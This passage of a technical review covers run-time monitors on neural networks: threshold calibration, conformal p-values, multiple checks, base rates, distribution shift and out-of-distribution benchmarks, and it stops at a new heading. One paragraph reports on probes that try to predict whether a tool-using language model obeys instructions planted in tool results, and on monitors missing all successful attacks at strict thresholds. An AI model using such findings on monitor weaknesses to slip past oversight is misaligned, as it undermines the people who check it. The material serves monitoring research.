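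The attacks were also unusually strong. They could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1. In the FGSM tests, NIC missed more than half of the altered images when the limit was about 0.03, but its detection rate roughly doubled when the limit rose to about 0.13. Changes of up to 0.3 are therefore probably much easier to detect. Ben Hmida and colleagues did not test NIC, so their results don't show that their detector is better.

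They compared the new detector with CIGA, an earlier detector that also uses graphs. CIGA caught 90% to 99.5% of the adversarial images, depending on the attack, and the new detector caught 98.3% to 99.75%. But they describe CIGA as learning only from ordinary inputs, while the new detector had the advantage of seeing adversarial examples during training.

In principle, the graph keeps information that NIC loses by replacing neurons with probe predictions, namely which neurons were active, how strongly, and how they connect. Ben Hmida and colleagues argue that NIC's probes may add redundant information that makes detection harder, but they have not tested how much the edges contribute to their results. They report graph sizes for three of the attacks on the CIFAR-10 network. The average number of nodes was 2,330 for all three, and the average number of edges varied by less than 0.2%. The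 detector may therefore rely mainly on the activation values stored in the nodes, in which case a simpler model without a graph might do as well.

The time needed to build each graph is unclear. The paper's text gives 15 to 25 milliseconds per image for the CIFAR-10 network, but its table gives 16 to 21 seconds, about a thousand times as long. Ben Hmida and colleagues appear to rely on the longer times, since they recommend the method for investigations after the fact and not for applications that need an immediate answer. Each graph takes 5.3 MB, so storing the graphs of a million images would take 5.3 TB.

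## Setting thresholds and checking relations at run time

A learned relation needs a threshold before it can be used as a run-time check, and users need to know how often the check will fire on ordinary inputs. They can't measure this rate on the inputs used to learn the relation. A box monitor, for example, never rejects an input it learned from, even if it rejects many new ones.

Analysts usually divide the ordinary inputs into three sets. They fit the relations on the first, choose the threshold on the second (the calibration set), and measure the false-alarm rate on the third. They need the third set because a threshold chosen to give 1% false alarms on the calibration set is partly fitted to chance features of that set, so it may give a different rate on new inputs.

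Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues divided robot recordings this way in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026). Their monitor is a probe on the activations of a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. For tasks the probe trained on, they used 65% of the runs for fitting, 15% for deciding when to stop training, 10% for calibration and 10% for testing.

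The set used to limit false alarms should contain only inputs that the model handles correctly. If it also contains errors with high suspicion scores, the threshold will be too high and the check will miss similar errors later.

### How often one relation may fail

Suppose a relation holds on all n held-out inputs. Its true failure rate p may still be above zero. If the inputs are independent, the chance of seeing no violations is (1 − p)^n. The largest failure rate that leaves this chance at 5% is

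p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is close to −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. With 3,000 inputs and no violations, the analyst can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.1%. Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial experienced. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for trials with more than 30 participants.

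If there are k violations, the upper limit is the value of p at which k or fewer violations would have a 5% chance:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i inputs out of n. For 3,000 held-out inputs, this gives:

| Violations | Observed rate | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.16% |
| 3 | 0.10% | 0.26% |
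| 10 | 0.33% | 0.56% |

The monitoring tool by Azeem and colleagues uses a simpler formula based on the normal distribution, which works poorly for rare violations. For 3 violations in 3,000 inputs, it gives an interval from −0.01% to 0.21%. For no violations, it gives an interval of zero width, which would mean the relation can never fail.

Daikon's coincidence test also uses the expression (1 − p)^n, but it assumes a value for p and compares the result with its probability limit. The held-out bound treats p as unknown. In the earlier example, where x is 0 only once in 10,000 samples, Daikon wrongly reports x ≠ 0 after 919 samples without a zero. With the same number of held-out samples and no zeros, the bound shows only that x is 0 in at most 0.33% of samples, which is correct. The bound applies to future inputs and requires no assumption about how the values of x are distributed.

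The 3/n bound requires the analyst to choose the relation before looking at the held-out inputs. Suppose 10,000 relations each fail on 0.1% of ordinary inputs. Each has about a 5% chance of showing no violations on 3,000 held-out inputs, so about 500 of them will show none. If the analyst keeps those 500, the lack of violations is no evidence that they are better than the rest. A bound that holds for all 10,000 relations at once, with 95% confidence, is about 12.2/n instead of 3/n, or 0.4% for n = 3,000.

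### Conformal p-values

Many checks produce a suspicion score, such as a distance from the recorded activations, and have no natural threshold. Conformal calibration compares a new input's score with the scores of n calibration inputs. If higher scores are more suspicious, the conformal p-value is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1)

The check raises an alarm if p is at most α, the false-alarm rate the user will accept.

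For example, take nine calibration scores: 1.1, 1.4, 1.9, 2.0, 2.3, 2.8, 3.1, 3.6 and 5.2. Two of them are at least as high as a new score of 3.4, so its p-value is 3/10. A new score of 6.0 is higher than all nine, so its p-value is 1/10.

This works because an ordinary input's score is equally likely to be in any of the ten positions when all ten scores are sorted, so it has a 1/10 chance of being the highest. In general, p is at most k/(n + 1) only if the new score is among the k highest of all n + 1, which has probability k/(n + 1) for an ordinary input. Ties can only make the p-value larger. The 1 in the numerator counts the new input itself. Without it, a score of 6.0 would have a p-value of zero, even though an ordinary input has a 1/10 chance of scoring higher than the other nine.

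The argument requires exchangeability but no assumption about the shape of the distribution. *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (2026), which applies conformal methods to the internal vectors of language models, defines a set of examples as exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint probability distribution unchanged. Independent examples from one source are exchangeable. So are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, even though each card dealt affects which ones remain. The proof uses exchangeability only once, to show that the new score is equally likely to be in any position.

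That step can fail if the analyst fits the score on the calibration inputs, because those inputs will then tend to score lower than new ones. *ConfHit* (2026) therefore requires the score to be trained independently of the calibration data. The step also fails if the new inputs come from a different source.

Conformal calibration limits false alarms but not misses. A check that gave every input a random score would have the same guarantee. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) calibrated a probe that separates true statements from false ones using a language model's activations. The calibration was supposed to make the probe reject statements that were neither, but the probe still accepted most of them as true or false.

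A high AUROC doesn't ensure detection at a strict threshold either. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested monitors for a language model that uses software tools. Some tool results contained instructions planted by an attacker, and the monitors used activations to predict whether the model would follow them. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.92, but with a threshold set for at most 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the attack succeeded at least once.

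### An unlucky calibration set

A conformal p-value gives the promised false-alarm rate only on average over all the calibration sets an analyst might have drawn. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, point out that this may not satisfy an analyst who has only one set. Suppose the analyst wants a rate of 0.1% and has 999 calibration inputs. The check then fires when a new score is higher than every calibration score. If the highest calibration score happens to be low, the check will fire too often for as long as it is in use. There is a 37% chance that the true rate is above 0.1%, and a 5% chance that it is above 0.3%.

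This 0.3% is the 3/n rule again, since no calibration input scored above the threshold. To be 95% confident that the rate is at most α, an analyst needs at least

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α)

calibration inputs. That is 29 for a rate of 10%, 59 for 5% and 2,995 for 0.1%. In one of Gao's experiments there were only 23 independent calibration examples, too few for either 5% or 10%, so the monitor set no threshold and raised no alarms. Gao reports this as an abstention, because a false-alarm rate of zero would have looked like a success.

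Bates and colleagues also adjust the p-values so that they are valid for nearly every calibration set. With 1,000 calibration inputs and 90% confidence, the adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038, which makes the check less sensitive.

On familiar robot tasks, Podolinsky and colleagues found that an ordinary conformal threshold met its false-alarm target in only 57% to 71% of experiments. The guarantee holds on average, so some experiments should miss the target, although small test sets probably added to the variation. Their own method sets a threshold only if, with high confidence, it will satisfy both a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum rate of early detection. The method found no such threshold in 4 to 7 of 14 experiments, depending on the target, but met both targets on familiar tasks in all the others.

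### Ten thousand checks at once

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% sounds low, but a network may have thousands of checks. If m checks are independent and each fires on a share p of ordinary inputs, the chance that at least one fires is 1 − (1 − p)^m:

| Checks, each with a 0.1% false-alarm rate | Chance of at least one alarm on an ordinary input |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |
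| 10,000 | 99.995% |

With 10,000 checks, an ordinary input breaks ten relations on average, and only about one input in 22,000 breaks none.

Repeating one check has the same effect. Gao calculates that a check with a 5% false-alarm rate, applied ten times during each task, raises at least one false alarm in 40% of tasks if the results are independent. The per-task rate is the one that matters to a user who has to review the whole task after any alarm.

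The simplest remedy is to keep fewer relations. Ten relations, each with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, together raise a false alarm on at most 1% of inputs. But the analyst has to decide which relations to drop without knowing which faults will occur.

A correction for multiple tests keeps all the relations and makes each check stricter. For an overall false-alarm rate of 1%, the Bonferroni correction allows each of 10,000 checks a rate of one in a million. The smallest possible conformal p-value is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration inputs, so the analyst would need at least 999,999 of them. The corrected checks also miss inputs that break many relations slightly.

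Gupta, Kaur and colleagues (2025), in *Polysemantic Dropout*, combined only three checks, one for each of three layers in language models specialised in medicine. Each check's score depends on how many of the layer's most active neurons they can switch off before the model's answer changes. They expected answers to questions outside the model's speciality to change sooner. They tried several rules for merging the three p-values, including the Bonferroni correction, which triples the smallest, and a rule that doubles the average. The Bonferroni correction suits faults that show up strongly in one layer. For example, p-values of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.6 give 0.03 under Bonferroni and 0.74 under averaging. Averaging suits faults that show up moderately in all three layers, since three p-values of 0.04 give 0.08 under averaging and 0.12 under Bonferroni.

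The measured false-alarm rate stayed within the limit at every setting for a model specialised in eye medicine, but exceeded it at some of the looser settings for one specialised in mental health. Gupta and colleagues attribute the excess to the calibration data.

The remaining remedy is to combine the checks into one score, such as the number of broken relations, and calibrate it. A 1% false-alarm rate then needs 99 calibration inputs, or 299 for 95% confidence, however many relations there are. Gao does this for repeated checks by calibrating on the highest score in each task. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) instead gives each moment of a robot's run its own threshold, and calibrates the thresholds together so that the limit on false alarms applies to the whole run.

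For thousands of relations, a joint score is usually the best choice, but it can hide one serious violation among many harmless ones. If ordinary inputs break ten relations on average, an input that breaks eleven will not stand out, even if the extra violation is serious. Weighting the relations or checking a few important ones separately can help.

### What dependence changes

Checks on one layer are rarely independent, because its neurons share their inputs. If each of m checks has an alarm rate of p, the chance of at least one alarm can be anywhere from p, if all the checks fire together, to mp, if no two do (or 100%, if mp exceeds that). For 100 checks, each with an alarm rate of 0.1%, the range is 0.1% to 10%.

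Suppose the 10,000 checks consist of 100 groups, and the 100 checks in each group always fire together. An ordinary input still breaks ten relations on average, but the distribution is very different:

| | Independent checks | 100 groups of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of broken relations | 10 | 10 |
| Inputs that break at least one | 99.995% | 9.5% |
| Inputs that break at least 19 | 0.7% | 9.5% |
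| Inputs that break more than 100 | almost none | 0.5% |

An analyst who assumed independence might raise an alarm at 19 broken relations and expect 0.7% false alarms, but the actual rate in the grouped case would be 9.5%. Calibrating the count on real inputs avoids this mistake because the calibration counts already reflect the dependence. The Bonferroni correction also remains valid, but it is stricter than necessary here because it allows for 10,000 separate checks when there are only 100.

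P-values for different inputs also depend on each other, because they share a calibration set. Fisher's method, a standard way to pool p-values, can test whether a batch contains any unusual inputs, but this dependence can raise its false-alarm rate. Bates and colleagues showed that if the batch is three times as large as the calibration set, and both are large, a test meant to have a 5% false-alarm rate has one of 20.5%.

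### How many alarms are real

Even a check with a known false-alarm rate may produce mostly false alarms if real faults are rare. Let π be the base rate, the share of inputs on which the model is wrong. By Bayes' rule, the share of alarms that are real is

π × detection rate / (π × detection rate + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate)

The table shows this for a check that detects 90% of faults and has a 1% false-alarm rate:

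| Faults per 100,000 inputs | Faults detected | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 45,000 | 500 | 98.9% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 900 | 90.9% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 990 | 47.6% |
| 100 | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |

The first row resembles an experiment that mixes equal numbers of good and bad inputs. The last row may be closer to ordinary use, where the same check produces eleven false alarms for each real one. For about half of the alarms to be real at that base rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.09%.

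Podolinsky and colleagues use this formula to give users a guaranteed minimum for the share of alarms that are real. They insert the lowest detection rate and the highest false-alarm rate that their calibration allows. In their simulated robot tasks, at least 58% to 71% of alarms should be real, depending on the chosen false-alarm target. The share would be much lower for a robot that seldom fails, even with the same two rates.

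Someone who reviews inputs in batches can limit the share of flagged inputs that are false alarms without knowing the base rate. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the batch's m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k × q/m, and flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues proved that with conformal p-values, the expected share of ordinary inputs among those flagged is at most q, on average over calibration sets. The procedure needs a lot of calibration data when faults are rare. Flagging 100 inputs out of 100,000 with q = 10% requires the 100th p-value to be at most 0.0001, which is impossible with fewer than 9,999 calibration inputs.

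### Running cost

Simple checks add little computation because the network has already computed the activations. A range check takes two comparisons per neuron. A Mahalanobis distance over 4,096 coordinates takes about 17 million multiplications, while a language model with 8 billion weights takes roughly 8 billion for each token. Computing the distance for one layer adds about 0.2% to the model's multiplications, and computing it for all 32 layers adds about 7%.

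Gao found that copying out one layer's activations did not measurably slow a 7-billion-weight model when it handled one request at a time. The probe by Podolinsky and colleagues takes 0.12 milliseconds per step on a graphics processor, compared with 54 milliseconds for the robot model. A method that compares each new vector with stored training vectors took 13 milliseconds and 3 GB of memory. The method by Gupta and colleagues needs far more computation because it regenerates the answer after switching off each group of neurons, then uses another language model to check whether the meaning has changed.

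### Responding to an alarm

The right response to an alarm depends on how many alarms are real and how much harm a mistake would do. Logging is suitable even when most alarms are false. A log also shows whether the alarm rate has changed. If a check calibrated to 1% starts firing on 3% of inputs, either the inputs have changed or the model is making more errors.

Abstaining means withholding the model's answer. At the lowest base rate in the table, this blocks eleven good answers for each bad one, so it makes sense only if a bad answer does more than eleven times as much harm as a missing one.

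Falling back means switching to something simpler or safer, such as a backup sensor or a slower speed. Ferreira and colleagues treat choosing a response as a separate design problem from detection, because the right response depends on the kind of fault. A backup sensor can help if the camera is faulty. But if a dog runs onto the road and the network has no category for dogs, classifying it again can't give the right answer, so the response must be safe without a correct classification.

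Having a person review each alarm is the most flexible response, but also the slowest. A service with a million inputs a day and a 1% false-alarm rate produces about 10,000 false alarms daily. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take 42 people eight hours.

A system can combine these responses by logging at a low threshold and interrupting the model only at a high one. It can also choose a response based on the predicted fault. The probe by Podolinsky and colleagues estimates which of ten kinds of failure is coming, so the system can stop the robot, retry or call a person. In one demonstration, the alarm paused a robot before it dropped a bowl into the wrong compartment, and the robot completed the task after its gripper's position was corrected. Podolinsky and colleagues did not systematically measure how often such interventions help, and an accurate alarm doesn't guarantee that they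 will. Gao cites research in which a warning model had an AUROC of 0.94, but acting on its warnings could make an agent succeed less often.

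## Why a relation can fail on unfamiliar inputs, and how to test it

A threshold set on held-out data limits false alarms only while new inputs come from the same source. When the source changes, some relations keep holding because they follow from the network's weights. Others held only because of how the recorded inputs were chosen, and may fail on most new inputs.

### Relations fixed by the weights and relations inherited from the data

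Suppose two thermometers measure the temperature of the same machine, and a network reads both values, x₁ and x₂. Its first layer has three neurons:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₂)
- h₃ = ReLU(2x₁)

Both thermometers worked throughout the training period, so x₁ = x₂ in every training input:

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 90 |
| −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

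Two relations, h₃ = 2h₁ and h₁ = h₂, hold in every row. The weights guarantee h₃ = 2h₁, because ReLU(2x₁) = 2 ReLU(x₁) for every number x₁. But h₁ = h₂ holds only because the two thermometers gave the same reading in every row. Similarly, N stayed in [7..13] in the array-sum program only because of the test suite.

No number of training samples can tell these relations apart, because every sample would satisfy both, and so would held-out rows from the same period. A single targeted input is enough to distinguish them. If x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, then h₁ = 1, h₂ = 3 and h₃ = 2, which breaks h₁ = h₂.

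Random inputs can also expose an inherited relation. If x₁ and x₂ are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, h₁ = h₂ holds only when both are negative, which happens a quarter of the time. The chance that it holds on ten random inputs in a row is about one in a million. But a relation that fails only in a small region could easily hold on thousands of random inputs, so only a proof can show that the weights guarantee it.

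The weights guarantee some relations for only some inputs. In the small network from the first section, they guarantee b₁ = 0.5a₁ only for inputs that leave a₂ off. Prophecy's bounded proofs likewise cover only the inputs in a box around the recorded ones.

Checking a relation at run time provides no information about the input if the relation holds for every input, whether by construction or because the weights fix it. Only an inherited relation can reveal an unfamiliar input, because it may fail on one.

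A broken inherited relation can still be informative because the model's accuracy often depends on the same regularity. During training, the size of each weight's update depends on the input it multiplies. If the thermometer readings x₁ and x₂ are always equal, a first-layer neuron's weights on them receive identical updates, so the difference between the weights stays at its random starting value (or shrinks towards zero, if the training method shrinks all weights). The training data therefore don't determine how the network should respond when the thermometers disagree.

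### Four outcomes on an unfamiliar input

Suppose the network reports that the machine is too hot when h₃ is above 100, which means that x₁ is above 50. The true limit is also 50 degrees. A check raises an alarm when h₁ and h₂ differ. Here are four situations that did not occur in training:

| Situation | True temperature | x₁, x₂ | h₁ = h₂ | Network's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record heat | 70 | 70, 70 | holds | too hot (right) | correct silence |
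| Second thermometer fails | 60 | 60, 0 | breaks | too hot (right) | false alarm |
| First thermometer fails | 60 | 0, 60 | breaks | not too hot (wrong) | useful warning |
| Both thermometers read 40 too low | 60 | 20, 20 | holds | not too hot (wrong) | miss |

The check can't tell which thermometer failed, because the relation breaks by the same amount either way. The alarm is useful for detecting wrong answers only if the network relies on the thermometer that failed. An engineer might still want to know that the other thermometer failed, but for a different purpose.

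The miss is harder to fix because the thermometers read 20 and 20, just as they would on an ordinary cool day. Every activation in the network is therefore the same as on that day, and no check on activations can detect the error. This means that an intact relation does not prove that the output is correct.

Ferreira and colleagues summarise a 2023 argument by Guérin and three co-authors that some inputs from outside the training distribution are safe and some from inside it are dangerous. They also consider "outside the distribution" ambiguous. Azeem and colleagues illustrate the ambiguity with a traffic sign that has a picture of a truck on it. The sign looks nothing like the photographs in CIFAR-10, but a network trained on CIFAR-10 may correctly label it "truck".

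A detector can be much better at finding unfamiliar inputs than at finding errors. Suppose a classifier trained only on daytime photographs processes 900 photographs taken by day and 100 taken at night. It makes 45 errors on the daytime photographs and 20 on the night photographs. A detector that flags exactly the night photographs has an AUROC of 1 for detecting night photographs. But the classifier got 80 of those 100 photographs right, and the detector misses 45 of the 65 errors, so its AUROC for detecting errors is only 0.61.

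Detecting unfamiliar inputs is more like detecting misclassifications when the inputs belong to new classes. A classifier with no category for dogs can't label a dog correctly, so every alarm on a dog is justified. But a detector of unusual inputs isn't designed to flag the classifier's errors on familiar classes.

### How far the violation rate can rise

The total variation distance measures how much two distributions differ. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any one set of inputs A:

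TV(P, Q) = max over A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

The inputs that break a relation form one such set. If P is the distribution of the recorded inputs and Q that of the new ones, then

violation rate under Q ≤ violation rate under P + TV(P, Q)

For example, suppose 90% of the recorded photographs show daytime and 10% show night, while the new ones are 40% day and 60% night, with no other differences. The distance is 0.5. If a relation failed on 0.1% of the recorded photographs, adding the distance gives an upper bound of 50.1% on its failure rate for the new ones.

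This limit is the same for every relation, so it can be far too high for some of them. If the thermometers never agree in the new data, the distance is 1. The violation rate of h₁ = h₂ can then rise from 0% to 100%, while the rate for h₃ = 2h₁ stays at 0%.

When inputs have many dimensions, the distance is also close to 1 for many small shifts. Suppose a new camera raises each pixel's average value by a twentieth of a standard deviation. For one normally distributed pixel, the distance is only 0.02. For 10,000 independent pixels, it is 0.99, because the tiny differences together make it possible to tell reliably which camera took an image. The limit is then almost uninformative, even though a person might not notice any change.

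An analyst can get a tighter limit by comparing only the activations that appear in the relation. But this requires recordings from the new source, and the analyst could use those recordings to count the violations directly.

### Reweighting the held-out inputs

Without recordings from the new source, an analyst can sometimes estimate the new violation rate by reweighting the old inputs. Each held-out input x gets the weight

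w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

where p and q are its probabilities under the old and new distributions. The estimate is the average of the weights over all n inputs, counting only those that break the relation:

estimated rate = (1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) × [relation breaks on xᵢ]

The bracket is 1 if the relation breaks and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a relation fails on 0.1% of daytime photographs and 2% of night photographs. In the old mixture, 90% of photographs are from daytime and 10% from night, so the violation rate is 0.29%. To estimate the rate for a new mixture of 40% day and 60% night, we weight each day photograph by 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, and each night photograph by 0.6/0.1, or 6. The estimated rate rises to 1.24%.

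The large weights make this estimate less precise. The 1,000 held-out photographs now provide about as much information as 265 unweighted ones, according to a standard formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw².

Reweighting works only if the distributions overlap and the analyst knows their ratio. Suppose the new photographs are 40% day, 40% night and 20% fog, but the recordings contain no fog. Reweighting then can't estimate how often the relation fails in fog. The day and night photographs contribute 0.84 percentage points to the violation rate, and the fog could add anything from 0 to 20. The ratio is also much harder to estimate for whole images than for two labelled groups, and a hidden difference, such as brighter headlights, would make the weights wrong.

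### When a detector can learn from ordinary inputs alone

Some researchers have asked whether any algorithm could learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from ordinary ones. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, define a detector's risk as

R(α) = (1 − α) × R_in + α × R_out

where α is the share of unfamiliar inputs, R_in is the error rate on ordinary inputs and R_out the error rate on unfamiliar ones. The task is learnable for a family of distribution pairs if some algorithm's risk approaches the lowest possible risk as the number of ordinary samples grows, whichever pair from the family it faces.

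Overlap between ordinary and unfamiliar inputs prevents this. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10 for ordinary inputs and from 8 to 18 for unfamiliar ones. A threshold of 10 misses 20% of the unfamiliar inputs, and a threshold of 8 raises false alarms on 20% of the ordinary ones. The better threshold depends on α, which can't be estimated from the ordinary samples.

Fang and colleagues show that learning requires the lowest possible risk to satisfy

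min R(α) = (1 − α) × min R_in + α × min R_out

In the example, a detector that accepts everything has an R_in of 0, and one that rejects everything has an R_out of 0. The right side of the condition is therefore 0. But if α is 0.5, no detector can have a risk below 10%, because ordinary and unfamiliar inputs are equally common between 8 and 10. The condition fails, so the task isn't learnable.

This overlap can arise inside a network even if the inputs don't overlap, because different inputs can produce the same activations. In the small network, for example, (1, −1) and (4.5, 0.5) produce the same activations in layer 2.

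Ruling out overlap still doesn't guarantee learnability. For detectors built from fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues prove that the family of all non-overlapping pairs is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. In that case, an algorithm could in principle memorise every input that occurs and reject the rest. The number of possible digital images is finite, but too large for this to help much in practice. An MNIST image has 784 pixels with 256 possible values each, so there are about 10^1888 possible images.

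Unfamiliar inputs are easier to detect when there is a gap between their distribution and that of ordinary inputs. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) study pairs of distributions in which every unfamiliar input is more than a distance τ from every ordinary one. An algorithm can then accept every input within τ of a recorded ordinary input and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms disappear as the recorded inputs come to cover the ordinary region.

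The paper also distinguishes uniform learnability, where one sample size is enough for every pair in the family, from non-uniform learnability, where the required size can vary between pairs without an upper limit. A gap guarantees non-uniform learnability, and it guarantees uniform learnability if the ordinary regions also have a limited diameter. Both results hold without a gap if the distributions don't overlap and either the ordinary or the unfamiliar inputs have a sufficiently smooth density. If non-overlap is the only assumption, even non-uniform learnability is impossible.

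The sample sizes can still be enormous. Dividing a cube with sides of length 1 into cells with sides of 0.1 gives 10 cells per dimension, so a layer with 32 activations has 10^32 cells. The method is practical only if the ordinary activations occupy a tiny part of that space. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well on benchmarks because the benchmark data have favourable properties like this one.

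The impossibility results rule out a guarantee for all shifts, but they concern whole families of distributions, so they don't imply that a given detector will fail on a given shift. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended the results to AUROC and concluded that nobody should expect a detector that works everywhere.

### One monitor, many kinds of shift

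Experiments with image classifiers show how much the kind of shift matters. Azeem and colleagues used their tool, Monitizer, to test monitors on a network trained on MNIST digits. Some of the unfamiliar images were distorted digits, and others came from different datasets. The table gives AUROCs for four of the monitors. GradNorm uses the size of an input's gradients, energy combines all the class scores, MaxLogit uses the highest class score, and the last uses Mahalanobis distance.

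| Images | GradNorm | Energy | MaxLogit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with noise | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Digits with higher contrast | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Digits with inverted colours | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Rotated digits | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| Japanese characters | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

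GradNorm detected noise better than any other monitor, but it rated almost every inverted digit as more normal than any ordinary digit. An analyst who tested the monitors only on noise would therefore have chosen one that fails on inverted images.

However, the table's ranking of the monitors is unreliable. The energy and MaxLogit columns add up to 1 in every row, but the two scores should order inputs almost identically, because the highest class score usually dominates the energy. The most likely explanation is that one of them has the wrong sign. Several other monitors in the study may have the same fault, because their AUROCs are also far below 0.5, including 0.02 for a nearest-neighbour method on the photographs. The finding about GradNorm would hold even if its sign were wrong, because reversing its scores would raise its AUROC of 0.00 to 1.00 but lower its AUROC of 0.89 to 0.11.

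The Mahalanobis figures come from a graphics processor. On an ordinary processor, the AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.12 for inverted digits and from 1.00 to 0.46 for photographs. Azeem and colleagues traced this to rounding differences of up to 0.000001, which caused very large changes in the estimated covariance matrix. Directions with almost no variation probably contribute, because the Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance in each direction.

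They also measured how often three monitors raised an alarm at a fixed threshold. One was a box monitor, and another fitted normal distributions to the activations:

| Images | Box | Normal distributions | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary digits (false alarms) | 9% | 29% | 3% |
| Digits with noise | 9% | 29% | 8% |
| Digits with inverted colours | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Japanese characters | 1% | 91% | 31% |
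| Clothing | 1% | 91% | 51% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0% | 99% | 17% |

The box monitor raised more alarms on ordinary digits than on clothing or photographs. The monitor with normal distributions flagged nearly all of the photographs, but on noisy digits it did no better than raising alarms at random at the same rate.

The settings explain part of this. Azeem and colleagues used a random search to tune each monitor to detect CIFAR-10 photographs while accepting at least 70% of ordinary digits. The monitor with normal distributions came close to the resulting limit of 30% false alarms, while the others did not. When they tuned the monitors on Japanese characters instead, the box monitor did better than the others on noisy and distorted digits, except for inverted ones. The choice of tuning data can therefore change which monitor looks best.

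They don't report whether the network classified the distorted digits correctly. If it read most of the noisy digits correctly, few alarms on them would be a good result.

### Near and far shifts

Benchmarks often separate near shifts, in which unfamiliar images resemble the ordinary ones, from far shifts, in which they look very different. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared about 40 methods on both. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the near images show other kinds of object, and the far images include digits, textures and scenery. For an ImageNet-1K classifier, the far images include plants from a nature website.

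The table shows AUROCs for four methods. ASH sets most activations in a late layer to zero before calculating a score from the output.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
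| ASH | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.96 |

No method was best everywhere. ASH had the highest scores of the four on ImageNet-1K and the lowest on CIFAR-10. On near shifts in ImageNet-1K, it was only slightly better than the highest softmax probability, which requires no recorded activations.

The gap between near and far shifts on ImageNet-1K is large partly because of how the groups were defined. With so many classes, Zhang and colleagues couldn't easily divide the image collections by meaning, so they put the ones that detectors found hard in the near group. The CIFAR groups are based on the images' content, and the gap between them is smaller. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the highest softmax probability even did better on near shifts (0.80) than on far ones (0.78).

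The best layers to monitor also depend on the shift. When Yahiaoui and colleagues tested their box method on CIFAR-100, monitoring three convolutional layers as well as the last hidden layer raised the AUROC on far shifts from 0.83 to 0.90, but lowered it on near shifts from 0.80 to 0.77. Earlier layers respond to edges and textures, which distinguish a digit from a photograph of an animal but not one kind of animal from another.

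Two methods from 2026 also did worse on near shifts than on far ones. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) measures how much the network's output on an input changes when the weights vary slightly. Its AUROCs were 0.85 on near shifts and 0.94 on far ones for CIFAR-10, and 0.77 and 0.86 for CIFAR-100. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) uses CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. With ImageNet-1K as the ordinary images, its AUROCs were 0.84 on NINCO, a near collection, and 0.97 on textures. But CLIP learned from a huge collection of captioned images, which may well have included the kinds of object that the test treats as unfamiliar.

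A method with AUROCs like these can still perform poorly at a practical threshold. Many papers therefore also report FPR95, the error rate on one group of images when the threshold handles 95% of the other group correctly. The CLIP method's FPR95 was 18% on textures but 61% on NINCO, where its AUROC was 0.84. *BootOOD* (2025) lists three older methods with AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.79 on near shifts for CIFAR-10, but FPR95 between 67% and 86%. In *RankOOD* (2025), FPR95 for the highest softmax probability averaged 55% on near collections and 35% on far ones.

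These benchmarks measure how well a detector finds inputs from new classes rather than classification errors. The ImageNet-1K classifier labels only 76% of ordinary images correctly. If a detector flags one of the mislabeled images, the benchmark still counts it as a false alarm.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a "full-spectrum" version, which counts blurred pictures, drawings and other unusual versions of the known classes as ordinary images, so a detector should accept a blurry dog. All the methods did poorly on this, which suggests that many of them respond to any change in appearance. But this version doesn't measure error detection either, because it treats a blurry dog as ordinary even if the classifier labels it a cat.

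### A test protocol

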